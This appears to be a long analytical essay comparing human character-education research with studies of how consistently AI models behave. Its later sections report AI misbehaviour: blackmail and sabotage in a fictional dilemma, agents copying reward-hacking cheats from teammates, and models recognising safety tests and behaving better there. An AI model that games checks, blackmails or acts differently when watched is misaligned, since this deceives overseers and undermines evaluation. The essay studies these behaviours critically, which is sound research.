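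Both views need some limit on exceptions, since a mixed trait with enough conditions attached would fit any behaviour. Local traits have a similar problem. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris's book never clearly defines what counts as one situation. A man might be honest at work, or only about financial disclosure, or only when his own ambitions are not involved. Doris also treats friendship as a situation, which lets him explain why people are more consistent with friends than with strangers. But people can be hurried or in a bad mood with their friends too, and Doris cites no evidence that this affects their behaviour less. Without a rule for what counts as one situation, a situationist can call a trait local no matter how many circumstances it covers.

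### How people acquire virtue

On education, Harman concluded that there is "no such thing as character building". Doris instead offers practical advice. In his example, your spouse is away and a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner, with plenty of wine. If you trust your character, you may go, confident that nothing will happen. Doris recommends staying at home, because you may sincerely value fidelity and still be unable to predict what you will do after a few glasses. More generally, he advises people to avoid situations that bring out the worst in them and seek out those that make good behaviour easy.

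The *Notre Dame* review suggests that Doris could also have recommended cultivating local traits, such as honesty with colleagues or compassion towards strangers. People would have to practise each trait separately. A school that wanted students to be honest in both exams and games would have to teach or supervise honesty in each, since a habit formed in one would probably not carry over to the other.

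Aristotle thought that moral education begins with habit. A child behaves well at first because adults require it, and shame and emulation give her reasons of her own to improve. She gradually comes to enjoy acting well and dislike acting badly. Kristjánsson stresses this training of the emotions, which Aristotle describes in more detail than any other part of moral education. Full virtue also requires practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for in light of a good life as a whole.

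Practical wisdom should allow virtue to carry over from one situation to another. A girl may stop copying in arithmetic because her teacher punishes it, but that habit gives her no reason to keep an honest score in a game. If she understands that copying deceives people who rely on the result, she has the same reason to score the game honestly and to point out a shopkeeper's mistake. Aristotelians can therefore accept that children's habits are narrow while disagreeing with situationists about what further education can achieve.

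Doris doubts that judgement carries over so easily from one situation to another. He cites research by the psychologist Stephen Ceci suggesting that people who are good at mathematics in the classroom may not do as well with similar calculations at work. If mathematical skill can fail to transfer, moral judgement may too. Doris and Stich also complain that theories of character education seldom rest on systematic evidence that different methods lead to different behaviour.

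The philosopher Mark Alfano proposes a third route, through other people's expectations. He argues that calling people virtuous can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since children become more studious when adults tell them they are hard-working. On this account, virtue depends on social reinforcement, so a person's generosity might weaken if she moved to a place where nobody thought of her as generous.

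An Aristotelian could still follow Doris's advice about the dinner. Kristjánsson notes that Aristotle would have accepted choosing one's situations as part of moral training. Choosing situations works best against temptations that people can foresee. Milgram's volunteers thought they had signed up for a study of learning, so they had no reason to stay away.

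## Trials of character education

Harman, Doris and the Aristotelians disagree about how far people can learn virtue, but neither the experiments they argue over nor the honesty tests involved teaching it. To find out whether character lessons work, researchers have to compare children who had them with similar children who did not.

In *Studies in Deceit*, Hartshorne and May found that children who went regularly to Sunday school, or who belonged to clubs that set out to teach honesty, generally cheated about as much as other children. This rough comparison can't show that the lessons failed, because families chose whether to take part. Some parents may have sent a son to a club because they caught him stealing, which would hide any good the club did. Families that cared about honesty may also have been keener on Sunday school, which would make attendance look useful even if the lessons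 did nothing. Random assignment avoids both problems because only chance decides who gets the lessons.

### The federal trial of seven school programmes

In 2010 the US Institute of Education Sciences published the results of a randomised trial of seven character education programmes. Sparks (2010), in *Study Finds Few Benefits in Character Education*, called it the largest federal study of such programmes up to then. The programmes included Positive Action, Second Step, Love in a Big World, and Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies (PATHS). Each was based on its own theory of how children improve, but in all of them the school's own staff taught every pupil.

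In the US National Science Foundation's *Social and Character Development Study (SACD)*, research teams at seven sites recruited 84 schools. Each team randomly assigned its schools to adopt a programme or carry on as before. The researchers followed one cohort of children from the start of third grade, in autumn 2004, to the end of fifth grade, and collected data five times. Only one school dropped out.

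The Social and Character Development Research Consortium's *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010) found no differences between the two groups of schools in pupils' social and emotional competence, behaviour, academic performance or view of their school. The table shows how many of the estimated effects Ruby and Doolittle (2010) report as statistically significant. The last column is 5% of the total, roughly the number expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

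| Analysis | Effects estimated | Significant | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes together, year by year | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Each programme, year by year | 420 | 16 (9 beneficial, 7 harmful) | 21 |
| Each programme, change over the whole trial | 126 | 6 (2 beneficial, 4 harmful) | 6 |
| Boys and girls separately, year by year | 54 | 8 | 3 |
| Children at different initial risk, year by year | 270 | 41 | 14 |

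Counting significant results is a crude way to summarise a trial, because many small benefits could each fall short of the threshold. But if the programmes had generally done some good, we would expect most of the significant results to be beneficial, and they were about evenly split between benefit and harm. The last two rows are harder to dismiss, and suggest that the programmes affected some children differently from others, although Ruby and Doolittle concluded that no particular subgroup had improved. A programme that helped some children and made others worse could leave the average unchanged.

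The schools that carried on as before also reported a variety of activities meant to develop character, though fewer than the programme schools, so the trial compared more character education with less. Greta Massetti, who ran the study in Buffalo, told On Board in *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (2010) that schools there used common strategies whether or not they had a programme. This weakens the trial as evidence against character education in general, but it is still good evidence about whether to buy a programme on top of what a school already does, which is the decision most schools face.

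Some of the programmes' investigators thought the trial had missed benefits. One of them, Brian Flay, had followed pupils in Positive Action through eighth grade, and told Education Week (2010) that those who stayed in the programme bullied less and used fewer drugs. He argued that effects take time to appear in poor, high-risk neighbourhoods. He may be right, but pupils who stay in a programme for years probably have more settled lives than those who leave, so comparing the two groups has some of the same weaknesses as comparing club members with other children.

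### What the trial measured

The researchers relied on questionnaires, which *Social and Character Development Multi-site Evaluation* (2004) reproduces. Children reported how often they had done various things in the past two weeks, on a scale from "never" to "many times". Parents and teachers rated the same children on responsibility, altruism, aggression and other conduct. Observers visited the schools to record the lessons and general atmosphere, but the researchers did not test whether children would cheat or steal when left alone.

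Honesty therefore had a very small part in the trial. A scale of minor delinquency, which also covered skipping class and being noisy, asked whether the child had copied homework or test answers and whether she had taken something that did not belong to her. Even these two items are hard to interpret, because a programme that made a girl more honest might stop her copying but might also make her more willing to admit to it, which would worsen her score.

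A different problem with the altruism questions is that the answers depend heavily on opportunity. The questions were about whether children had helped someone who fell down, or a younger child who was lost, and few children come across a lost child in any given fortnight. With thousands of pupils, these differences in opportunity average out between the two groups of schools, but they add a lot of noise, which makes a small improvement harder to detect.

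The parents' ratings are the closest thing to a test in an untrained setting, since parents mostly see their children away from the school that taught the lessons. If the programmes had produced something like a global trait, some of it should have shown up at home, but the trial found no sign of this.

### Why the meta-analyses look better

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have mostly been favourable to character education. *The impact of enhancing students' social and emotional learning* (Durlak, Weissberg and colleagues, 2011) combined 213 studies, with 270,034 pupils, of programmes that taught children to recognise emotions, control themselves, get along with others and make responsible decisions. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) combined 214 studies of character education. *The state of evidence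 for social and emotional learning* (Cipriano, Strambler and colleagues, 2023) covered 424 more recent studies from 53 countries and found improvements in skills, attitudes and behaviour.

To combine studies that used different scales, researchers divide the difference between the programme group's average and the control group's by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is called an effect size. Durlak and colleagues found an average of 0.30 across all outcomes, and Brown and colleagues found 0.24. If scores are normally distributed, an effect size of *d* means that a randomly chosen pupil from the programme will outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the control group with probability

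Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 0.24 this is 57%, where 50% would mean that the programme made no difference.

An overall average doesn't show how much each test differed from the lessons, which matters most for consistency. Durlak and colleagues separated the skills children showed in structured tasks, such as role-plays, interviews and questionnaires, from their everyday behaviour. A child who has spent a term practising how to settle quarrels in role-play should do well in another role-play, but we want to know whether she also settles quarrels in the playground.

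Shi, Cheung and Ni (2022), in *The effectiveness of Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies program*, used the same division for 20 studies of PATHS, and they also summarise two earlier reviews of Second Step. The gap appears in all four:

| Programmes reviewed | Effect on taught skills or knowledge | Effect on everyday social behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Many programmes (Durlak) | 0.57 (66%) | 0.24 (57%) |
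| PATHS | 0.16 (55%) | 0.04 (51%) |
| Second Step, first review | 0.77 (71%) | 0.06 (52%) |
| Second Step, second review | 1.08 (78%) | 0.19 (55%) |

After Second Step, a randomly chosen pupil from the programme would know more of its content than a randomly chosen control pupil about three times in four, but would behave better towards other people only slightly more than half the time. The effects of these programmes seem to have been mostly limited to what the lessons directly taught.

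Could the gap be an artefact, because everyday behaviour is harder to measure than performance in a role-play? Measurement noise does shrink effect sizes. If a measure has reliability ρ, the effect size falls to √ρ times its true value. To bring an effect of 0.57 down to 0.24, the ratings of everyday behaviour would need a reliability of about .18, even if the skill tests were perfect. Most of the measures in Durlak and colleagues' review met a standard of at least .60 or .70, which would leave the effect at .44 or higher. So noise explains some of the gap but not most of it. (The two columns also come from partly different sets of studies, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.)

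### Who does the rating

Researchers usually rely on someone's opinion of pupils' everyday behaviour, often that of the teacher who taught the lessons. That teacher knows which pupils had the programme and has put months of work into it, which may bias the report. In a trial of Second Step in 61 schools, Low (2015) found few effects on the average pupil. Children who started the year with weaker skills improved on 8 of 11 outcomes, but every significant finding came from teachers' reports.

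Durlak and colleagues found a similar pattern for positive social behaviour, where effects were larger when someone other than the child supplied the data. Teachers may have seen what they hoped to see, or they may have noticed real changes that seven-year-olds don't notice in themselves. Observers who do not know which schools have the programme could distinguish these explanations by watching children at the bus stop as well as in class.

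School records are less open to this kind of bias. In 35 studies, programmes raised test scores and grades by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil up about 11 percentile points. This is surprisingly large because most of the programmes did not teach reading or arithmetic. It suggests that well-run programmes can have effects outside the lesson, though the cause might be a calmer classroom rather than better character. Shi and colleagues found an academic effect of only 0.05 for PATHS.

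### How long the effects last

Only 33 of Durlak and colleagues' 213 studies checked on the children six months or more after the programme ended. In those studies the effect on skills was 0.26, compared with 0.57 immediately after the programme in the full set. The effect on everyday social behaviour was 0.17 rather than 0.24, and on conduct problems 0.14 rather than 0.22. The comparison is loose because the 33 studies may not have been typical. But if the figures are roughly right, the advantage in skills, measured on tasks like those in the lessons, fades fastest, and a small improvement in behaviour remains after most of that advantage has gone.

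Longer programmes did not do better either. In Durlak and colleagues' data, they were associated with smaller gains in skills, and Brown and colleagues found larger effects for single sessions, although there were few of these. The timing and content of the tests are a more likely explanation than a real advantage for short programmes, since researchers can test an hour's lesson the same afternoon, on exactly what they taught.

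### Small studies and unpublished ones

Suppose a programme has a tiny true effect of 0.05. A study with 50 pupils in each group estimates the effect with a standard error of about √(2/50), or 0.20, so only an estimate above 0.39 is a significant benefit. If journals accept only significant benefits, every estimate they publish from studies of this size will be at least about eight times the true effect. With 500 pupils in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.12, and the published exaggeration is much smaller.

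Both large meta-analyses found signs of this. Brown and colleagues' average effect fell when they corrected for selective publication, but stayed above zero. Durlak and colleagues made a similar correction for the programmes that followed recommended teaching practices. The programmes' estimated effect on skills fell from 0.69 to 0.45, while other estimates barely changed. These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, so they only reduce the worry.

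Classmates also resemble one another, and many studies ignored this. On the 1920s speed tests, the correlation between classmates' cheating was roughly .17. If conduct clusters like that today, a class of 25 carries about as much information as

25 / (1 + 24 × .17) ≈ 5

unrelated children. A study that compares two classes of 25 and treats them as 50 separate pupils can therefore easily mistake a difference between two classes for an effect of the programme. Durlak and colleagues redid their significance tests to allow for clustering, and only one of 24 findings disappeared. Their averages probably do not come from this error alone, but it makes many of the individual studies hard to trust.

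Poor randomisation is a less convincing explanation of the disagreement. Just under half of the studies Durlak and colleagues reviewed assigned pupils or classes at random, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the rest.

### How far the two kinds of evidence conflict

By a rough calculation, the federal trial would usually have missed effects smaller than about 0.10. The calculation assumes that half of the 84 schools had a programme and that 5% of the variation in children's conduct lies between schools, which makes the standard error of the difference at least √(2 × .05/42), or about 0.05. The trial would almost certainly have missed an effect of 0.04, the figure for PATHS and everyday social behaviour, but it should have detected one of 0.24, the figure from Durlak and colleagues.

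So the null result fits the stricter reviews quite well but the more generous ones badly. Shi and colleagues only accepted studies whose control group closely matched the programme group at the outset, with at least two teachers and 30 pupils in each group. They also excluded studies whose control group received a similar programme. Across the remaining studies, PATHS had an overall effect of 0.11. The size of the effect depended mainly on how often teachers gave the lessons, so the programme might work better in schools that deliver it in full. Durlak and colleagues likewise found weaker results where schools had trouble implementing a programme.

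A fair guess is that an ordinary programme in an ordinary school improves everyday behaviour a little, perhaps by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and improves performance on its own material considerably more. This evidence doesn't show whether a child who becomes kinder in class also becomes more honest in a game. The reviews by Durlak and Shi sort outcomes into six groups, from skills to academic performance, none of which is honesty.

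### Stories and moral reminders

Experiments on single methods can test honesty more directly. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) studied 268 Canadian children aged 3 to 7. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed what a toy was from its sound. The first two toys were easy to guess, such as a duck that quacked. For the third, the experimenter played music from a greeting card, so nobody could guess the toy. The experimenter then told the child not to peek and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 of the children peeked.

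The experimenter came back, covered the toy and read the child a story. Lying makes the hero's nose grow in "Pinocchio" and gets the boy eaten in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". In the third story, George Washington admits to cutting down his father's cherry tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. Then the experimenter asked each child to tell the truth, and asked whether they had peeked.

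Only the Washington story made a significant difference. Lee and colleagues say that the children who heard it were more than three times less likely to lie, but this figure is an odds ratio with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.9. In their discussion, they call the effect modest and put the reduction in lying at about 18%.

The researchers suspected that praise for honesty works better than the threat of punishment. To test this, they read another 60 children a version in which George lies, and his father finds out and takes away his axe. These children did not lie significantly less than the control group. However, the researchers compared each version only with the control story, so the evidence that one version works better than the other is weaker than it looks.

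The instructions are another problem, and they alone might explain why the new version failed. The experimenter had told children who heard the original story to be like George Washington. The procedure for the new version was otherwise identical, so she seems to have asked these children to be like George too, though in their version he had just lied to his father. The second experiment also reused the first experiment's results for the original story instead of testing it on new children. The evidence that the Washington story helps therefore comes from one group of 60 children, some of whom never peeked and had nothing to confess.

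The children heard the story after they had peeked, so it could only affect whether they confessed, and they had to decide within minutes. They had also just discussed whether lying is all right. This is more like reminding a child of a rule than changing her character, and researchers have tested reminders on much larger samples of adults.

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. They used the same number-pair task as Markowitz and Levine. Among people who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solutions than those who had recalled ten books they read in high school. Psychologists cited the result widely, and it suggested an easy way to make people honest.

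Ten years later, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) organised 25 repetitions with 5,786 people, all following a plan fixed in advance, and published the results in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. In the main analysis, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 more solutions after recalling the Commandments. The confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so if the reminder reduced cheating at all, the reduction was less than a tenth of a solution. The Washington story might work differently, because it asks children to imitate a hero, and small children are eager to please. But the 2008 result also came from a modest sample and a single manipulation, and I would want to see the story tested in several laboratories before reading it to a class to encourage honesty.

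### Moral reasoning

Aristotelians would not expect much from a reminder, since they think people carry virtue from one situation to another by understanding moral reasons. If they are right, we might expect people who spend their lives studying those reasons to behave better than others.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about behavior such as voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against what the professors had done. The ethicists did not behave unequivocally better than both other groups on any issue.

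The ethicists did hold stricter opinions, and 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. This resembles the weak link that Hartshorne and May found between children's moral knowledge and their cheating. The comparison has the same weakness as the Sunday-school one, because people choose to become ethicists, and some may do so because they find it hard to be good.

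Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) avoided this problem in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* They assigned 1,143 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the subject. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

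The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students before and after the class. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Few trials of character education have a measure this good. The students were buying lunch with nobody rating them, away from where they had learned the arguments.

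It is unclear whether the argument, the video, or the discovery that classmates disapproved of meat changed their behaviour. Brown and colleagues found above-average effects for another discussion-based method, Lawrence Kohlberg's, in which pupils debate what someone in a moral dilemma should do. But this practice may only make pupils better at discussing dilemmas, so restaurant receipts are more convincing evidence of changed behaviour than higher scores on further dilemmas.

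The meat class changed what students did at the lunch counter, but this behaviour concerned the subject they had just studied. To test the Aristotelian claim fully, researchers would also have to look for changes in behaviour that the class didn't cover, such as whether students bought fewer eggs from caged hens, gave more to charity, or stopped copying each other's essays.

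## How consistently AI models behave across situations

Language models are much easier to test than Hartshorne and May's pupils were, because researchers can repeat a test as often as they like on a model that has no memory of earlier attempts. Several teams have used this to measure how consistently existing models behave, without training them further.

### Correlations between alignment tests

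Jagadeesh and colleagues report the closest counterpart to the 1920s correlations in an appendix. They compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, using scores on 33 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as it should. The topics included deception, flattery, harmful requests, moral reasoning, factual accuracy and health advice. Some evaluations tested for reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. For each pair of evaluations, the researchers correlated the models' rankings.

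The average correlation was .107, about half the .20 between honesty tests. If one of these models behaves better than another on one test, it has only about a 53% chance of also doing so on a second. To see whether luck could explain the correlation, the researchers shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times. The average correlation then nearly always fell between −.019 and .029, so the tests do have something in common.

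Tests of the same kind often agreed much better, as tests of people did in the 1920s. Two tests of flattery correlated strongly, and so did two tests of whether a model holds back when it lacks the information to answer, but two tests of reward hacking did not.

The largest component accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores. As with the honesty tests, this figure is less impressive than it sounds, because scores from 13 models can have at most 12 components, and the largest accounted for between 15.3% and 20.8% even in the shuffled data. The real figure is about ten percentage points above the middle of that range.

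Some of the agreement might come from ability, since a model that knows more makes fewer factual errors. The researchers estimated each model's ability from tests of science, mathematics and programming, and removed the part of the alignment scores that ability could predict. The average correlation fell to .063, still higher than chance would produce.

The aggregation formula gives a rough idea of how useful such correlations are. The table assumes that all tests of the same kind correlate equally.

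| | Honesty tests on children | Alignment tests on OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two tests | .20 | .107 |
| Reliability of fifty tests together | .93 | .86 |
| Highest possible correlation with one further test | .45 | .33 |
| Best chance of picking the better of two on that test | 65% | 61% |

Fifty alignment tests would therefore rank the models quite reliably by their general behaviour, but would barely help predict which of two models will do better on the next test. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a similar check, leaving out one test at a time and using the largest component of the other 32 to predict the models' ranking on it. The average correlation was .288, close to the .29 predicted by the formula.

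The team's own test of seven traits, including truthfulness and fairness, did about as well. Its correlations with the other evaluations averaged .25, and the highest was .85, with a test of factual accuracy. With only 13 models, the highest of 32 correlations would typically reach about .6 by chance, so the connection is probably real but weaker than .85.

As with the children, a low correlation does not mean each model behaves erratically. All 13 could refuse nearly every harmful request on two tests and still rank in a different order on each. The models also come from one company and probably resemble one another more than a random group of children do. The 33 tests cover much more than honesty, so we would expect their results to correlate less than those of the honesty tests did.

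The correlation could also be too high. OpenAI's later models generally scored better than its earlier ones on the seven traits. If the company improved several kinds of behaviour separately between releases, newer models would do better on many tests without having any general disposition to behave well. Similarly, spelling would correlate with running speed in a group of children of very different ages, because both improve with age.

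### What models say about themselves

Other researchers have given models the personality questionnaires that psychologists use. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and two agent systems, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks. The questionnaire scored five broad traits, each out of 60. Under neutral conditions, the scores barely changed between trials. The researchers then told each system to imagine itself in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or after one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job.

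After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points, and its score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, rose by 11.6. In many of the imagined places, AutoGen, an agent system running on the same model, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness, while GPT-4o-mini on its own typically lost only about 2. The software around a model can evidently affect its answers a lot.

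Yu and colleagues conclude that models react far more strongly to life events than people do. But the people in the human studies had actually divorced or lost their jobs, while the models had only received a short description. A happily married person might also report a lot of anxiety if a psychologist asked her to answer as though she had just divorced. (The paper's text and table also disagree about how strongly one model, Claude Sonnet 4, reacted.) Direct instructions had an even larger effect. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 for extraversion when told to be highly extraverted and 20.9 when told to be the opposite. Such questionnaires may therefore mostly measure how well a model plays a part.

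Even the neutral scores may not be stable. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied more than people's when both answered questionnaires repeatedly. The models also answered inconsistently when the researchers reworded the questions. Rewording a question changes the situation much less than switching from an arithmetic test to a game. If a model's answer depends on the phrasing, its score on one questionnaire is poor evidence of how it will behave in a new task.

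### What models recommend

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with the advice they give. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and the control of emotion into 2,357 everyday dilemmas, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. They gave every dilemma to 25 models, 20 times each, and collected free-text answers, which another model then sorted. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 also chose between the two actions.

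In one dilemma, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked her savings or her work schedule. All ten people thought she should wait, but Grok 4 told her to book it at once. When 80–90% of people agreed on an action, even some of the best models recommended the opposite 15–20% of the time.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The researchers made this comparison only on dilemmas that divided people, where the impulsive choice was often reasonable, so the gap is less serious than it would otherwise be. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict which of them gave more impulsive advice, which is a more serious problem. Questionnaires work better for people, whose answers about honesty and humility helped predict who would lie about a die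 roll.

*Virtue Semantics* (2025) used several methods to measure how much Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 valued different virtues, and every model gave some inconsistent results. Even the most consistent model's values did not closely match its choices in simple moral dilemmas.

Within a single dilemma, however, the models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study usually gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time, even when people were evenly split. Suppose a model recommends the impulsive action in 55% of its answers overall, but repeats its usual answer 95% of the time within any one dilemma. About four-fifths of the variation in its answers then comes from differences between dilemmas, and the rest from chance. The model looks undecided between caution and impulse on average, but someone who has seen its answer to a particular dilemma can usually predict its next answer to the same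 one.

This resembles the stable profiles of the children at Mischel's summer camp. But the camp researchers first removed the pattern that all the children shared, and some of the models' consistency may come from dilemmas that lead every model to respond in a similar way.

### Changing one feature inside a model

Behaviour alone does not reveal whether anything inside a model connects its responses in different situations. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for such a connection in one small model. For each of the five broad traits, they collected 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, such as a sympathetic and a cold response to a friend's bad news. They searched for patterns of internal activity that appeared much more often with one kind of reaction than the other. For each trait, they then chose one of these patterns, called a feature,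 and weakened or strengthened it while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations.

| Trait | Advice showing the trait, feature weakened | Model unchanged | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, though openness barely changed. At least 94% of the answers remained coherent and usable, so garbled responses don't explain the differences. The same changes also affected the model's performance on other social tasks. For example, strengthening the feature for extraversion improved the model's expressive skill but made it worse at managing details.

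A single internal change can therefore shift a model's advice across a set of situations. We would expect this if the model had something like a general trait, but the shift does not show that the model normally behaves consistently. A few drinks may make someone more talkative at a party and at a work dinner, even if she is not usually talkative at either. The percentages are also averages, so a minority of the situations could account for most of the increase in extraversion.

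### A different name, or a set of tools

Small changes in a situation can also affect more serious misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a fictional dilemma about sabotaging cancer research and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude, and considerably more often when it had a different, randomly chosen name.

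Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a name, though it seems as trivial as a dime in a telephone booth, matters because Anthropic had trained good behaviour into a character called Claude. With another name, the model relied more on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. If so, the two versions of the dilemma look alike to an outsider but lead the model to play different characters. An actor who is honest at home is not usually considered inconsistent for lying when she plays Iago. But a model playing a character can still act in the real world, for example by sending emails if someone has connected it to an email account.

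The misbehaviour under the name Claude needs a different explanation. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues write that this had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat. In the dilemmas, however, the model acted on its own through tools, and its good behaviour in conversation did not fully carry over. That good behaviour looks more like a local trait than a global one. This explanation is inferred mainly from later experiments in which better safety training reduced the misbehaviour.

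Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on invented dilemmas that closely resembled the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike this training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, so the blackmail test alone would have made it look better behaved than it was.

### Cheating after a teammate's example

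AI agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent can read what another has done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent in the 17 experiments was a separate copy of a model working on a programming problem. One of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

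Only 7% of agents broke this rule when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Hartshorne and May could not tell whether classmates who cheated alike had influenced one another. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem. Every copy of a model starts out identical, so the difference between 4% and 94% must come from what the agents read.

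An example could encourage cheating by suggesting that it is allowed or by showing how to do it, and both seem to have mattered. Without any example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents with an empty record who did not read this, only 4 of 68 cheated. Seeing the method mattered too, because many agents copied a cheat that they had no reason to think was acceptable. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

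The models did not all respond equally. The table shows how often three of them cheated with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The example raised the average for every model and changed their ranking. GPT-4.1 cheated least when the record contained no cheats, at 9% compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but after a single example it cheated far more than Terra, at 86% compared with 58%. Each figure comes from 78 agents, so the first gap could be chance, but the second is too large for that. A company that tested these two models only without an example would have had no reason to expect GPT-4.1 to cheat more than Terra after seeing one.

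Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is strong evidence that the model is reliable in that kind of situation but weak evidence about other kinds. Even in that situation, a model that cheated 3% of the time could get the same result by luck. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

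Agents that had seen one accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. But when fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. The bad example seems to have worked mainly through the text still in the conversation. Vaid did no training, so the example could not have changed the model itself.

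A second kind of experiment put agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. A single planted cheat spread until 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So cheating did not always carry over, even from one programming problem to the next. None of the experiments tested whether an agent that copies a cheat in code would also deceive a customer.

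### Models that recognise tests

Most of these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Hartshorne and May could hide the purpose of their tests from children, but it has become difficult to hide a test from a language model. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognize a test. A model that does so may give the answers its evaluators hope for.

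Suppose two models behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. The first misbehaves in 20% of ordinary cases and recognises 90% of tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2%. The second misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but recognises only half of the tests, so its measured rate will be 5%, and it will look worse than the first model even though it behaves better in ordinary cases.

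If some models recognize tests better than others, this could also create correlations between test scores. Those models would do well on many tests, even if their honesty in ordinary use was unrelated to their other conduct. This might explain some of the average correlation of .107. But if every model recognized nearly every test, the scores would bunch near the top, and the correlations could shrink.

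Researchers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that allow this monitoring are weakening.

When models may recognise that they are being tested, comparing two versions of a test is safer than relying on a single measured rate. Vaid's agents may well have recognised the programming problems as tests, but their task was nearly the same whether they saw cheating or honest work, so recognition is unlikely to explain the jump from 4% to 94%.

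Developers can also build tests from real conversations, which should look much less artificial. Jagadeesh and colleagues consider this the strongest check on whether a model behaves well only in tests, though they accept that it is not conclusive. But most ordinary conversations, like most days in a person's life, probably contain few strong temptations. Tests of agents are harder to disguise because researchers usually have to imitate the email systems, files and databases an agent would use, and one inconsistent detail can reveal the test.

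## Experiments that train AI models on narrow good behaviour

In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published several experiments comparing models trained with and without a narrow set of good examples. These comparisons come closer to showing which part of training caused a model's behaviour, which tests of finished models cannot show.

Training can be narrow in its domain, its behaviour or its format. The domain is narrow if every example concerns one subject, such as health. The behaviour is narrow if every example teaches the same thing, such as not flattering the user. The format is narrow if every example involves the same sort of task, such as answering questions in conversation. If training on health conversations also makes a model more honest in conversations about law, its honesty has spread to a new domain, but not necessarily to a new format, such as editing files.

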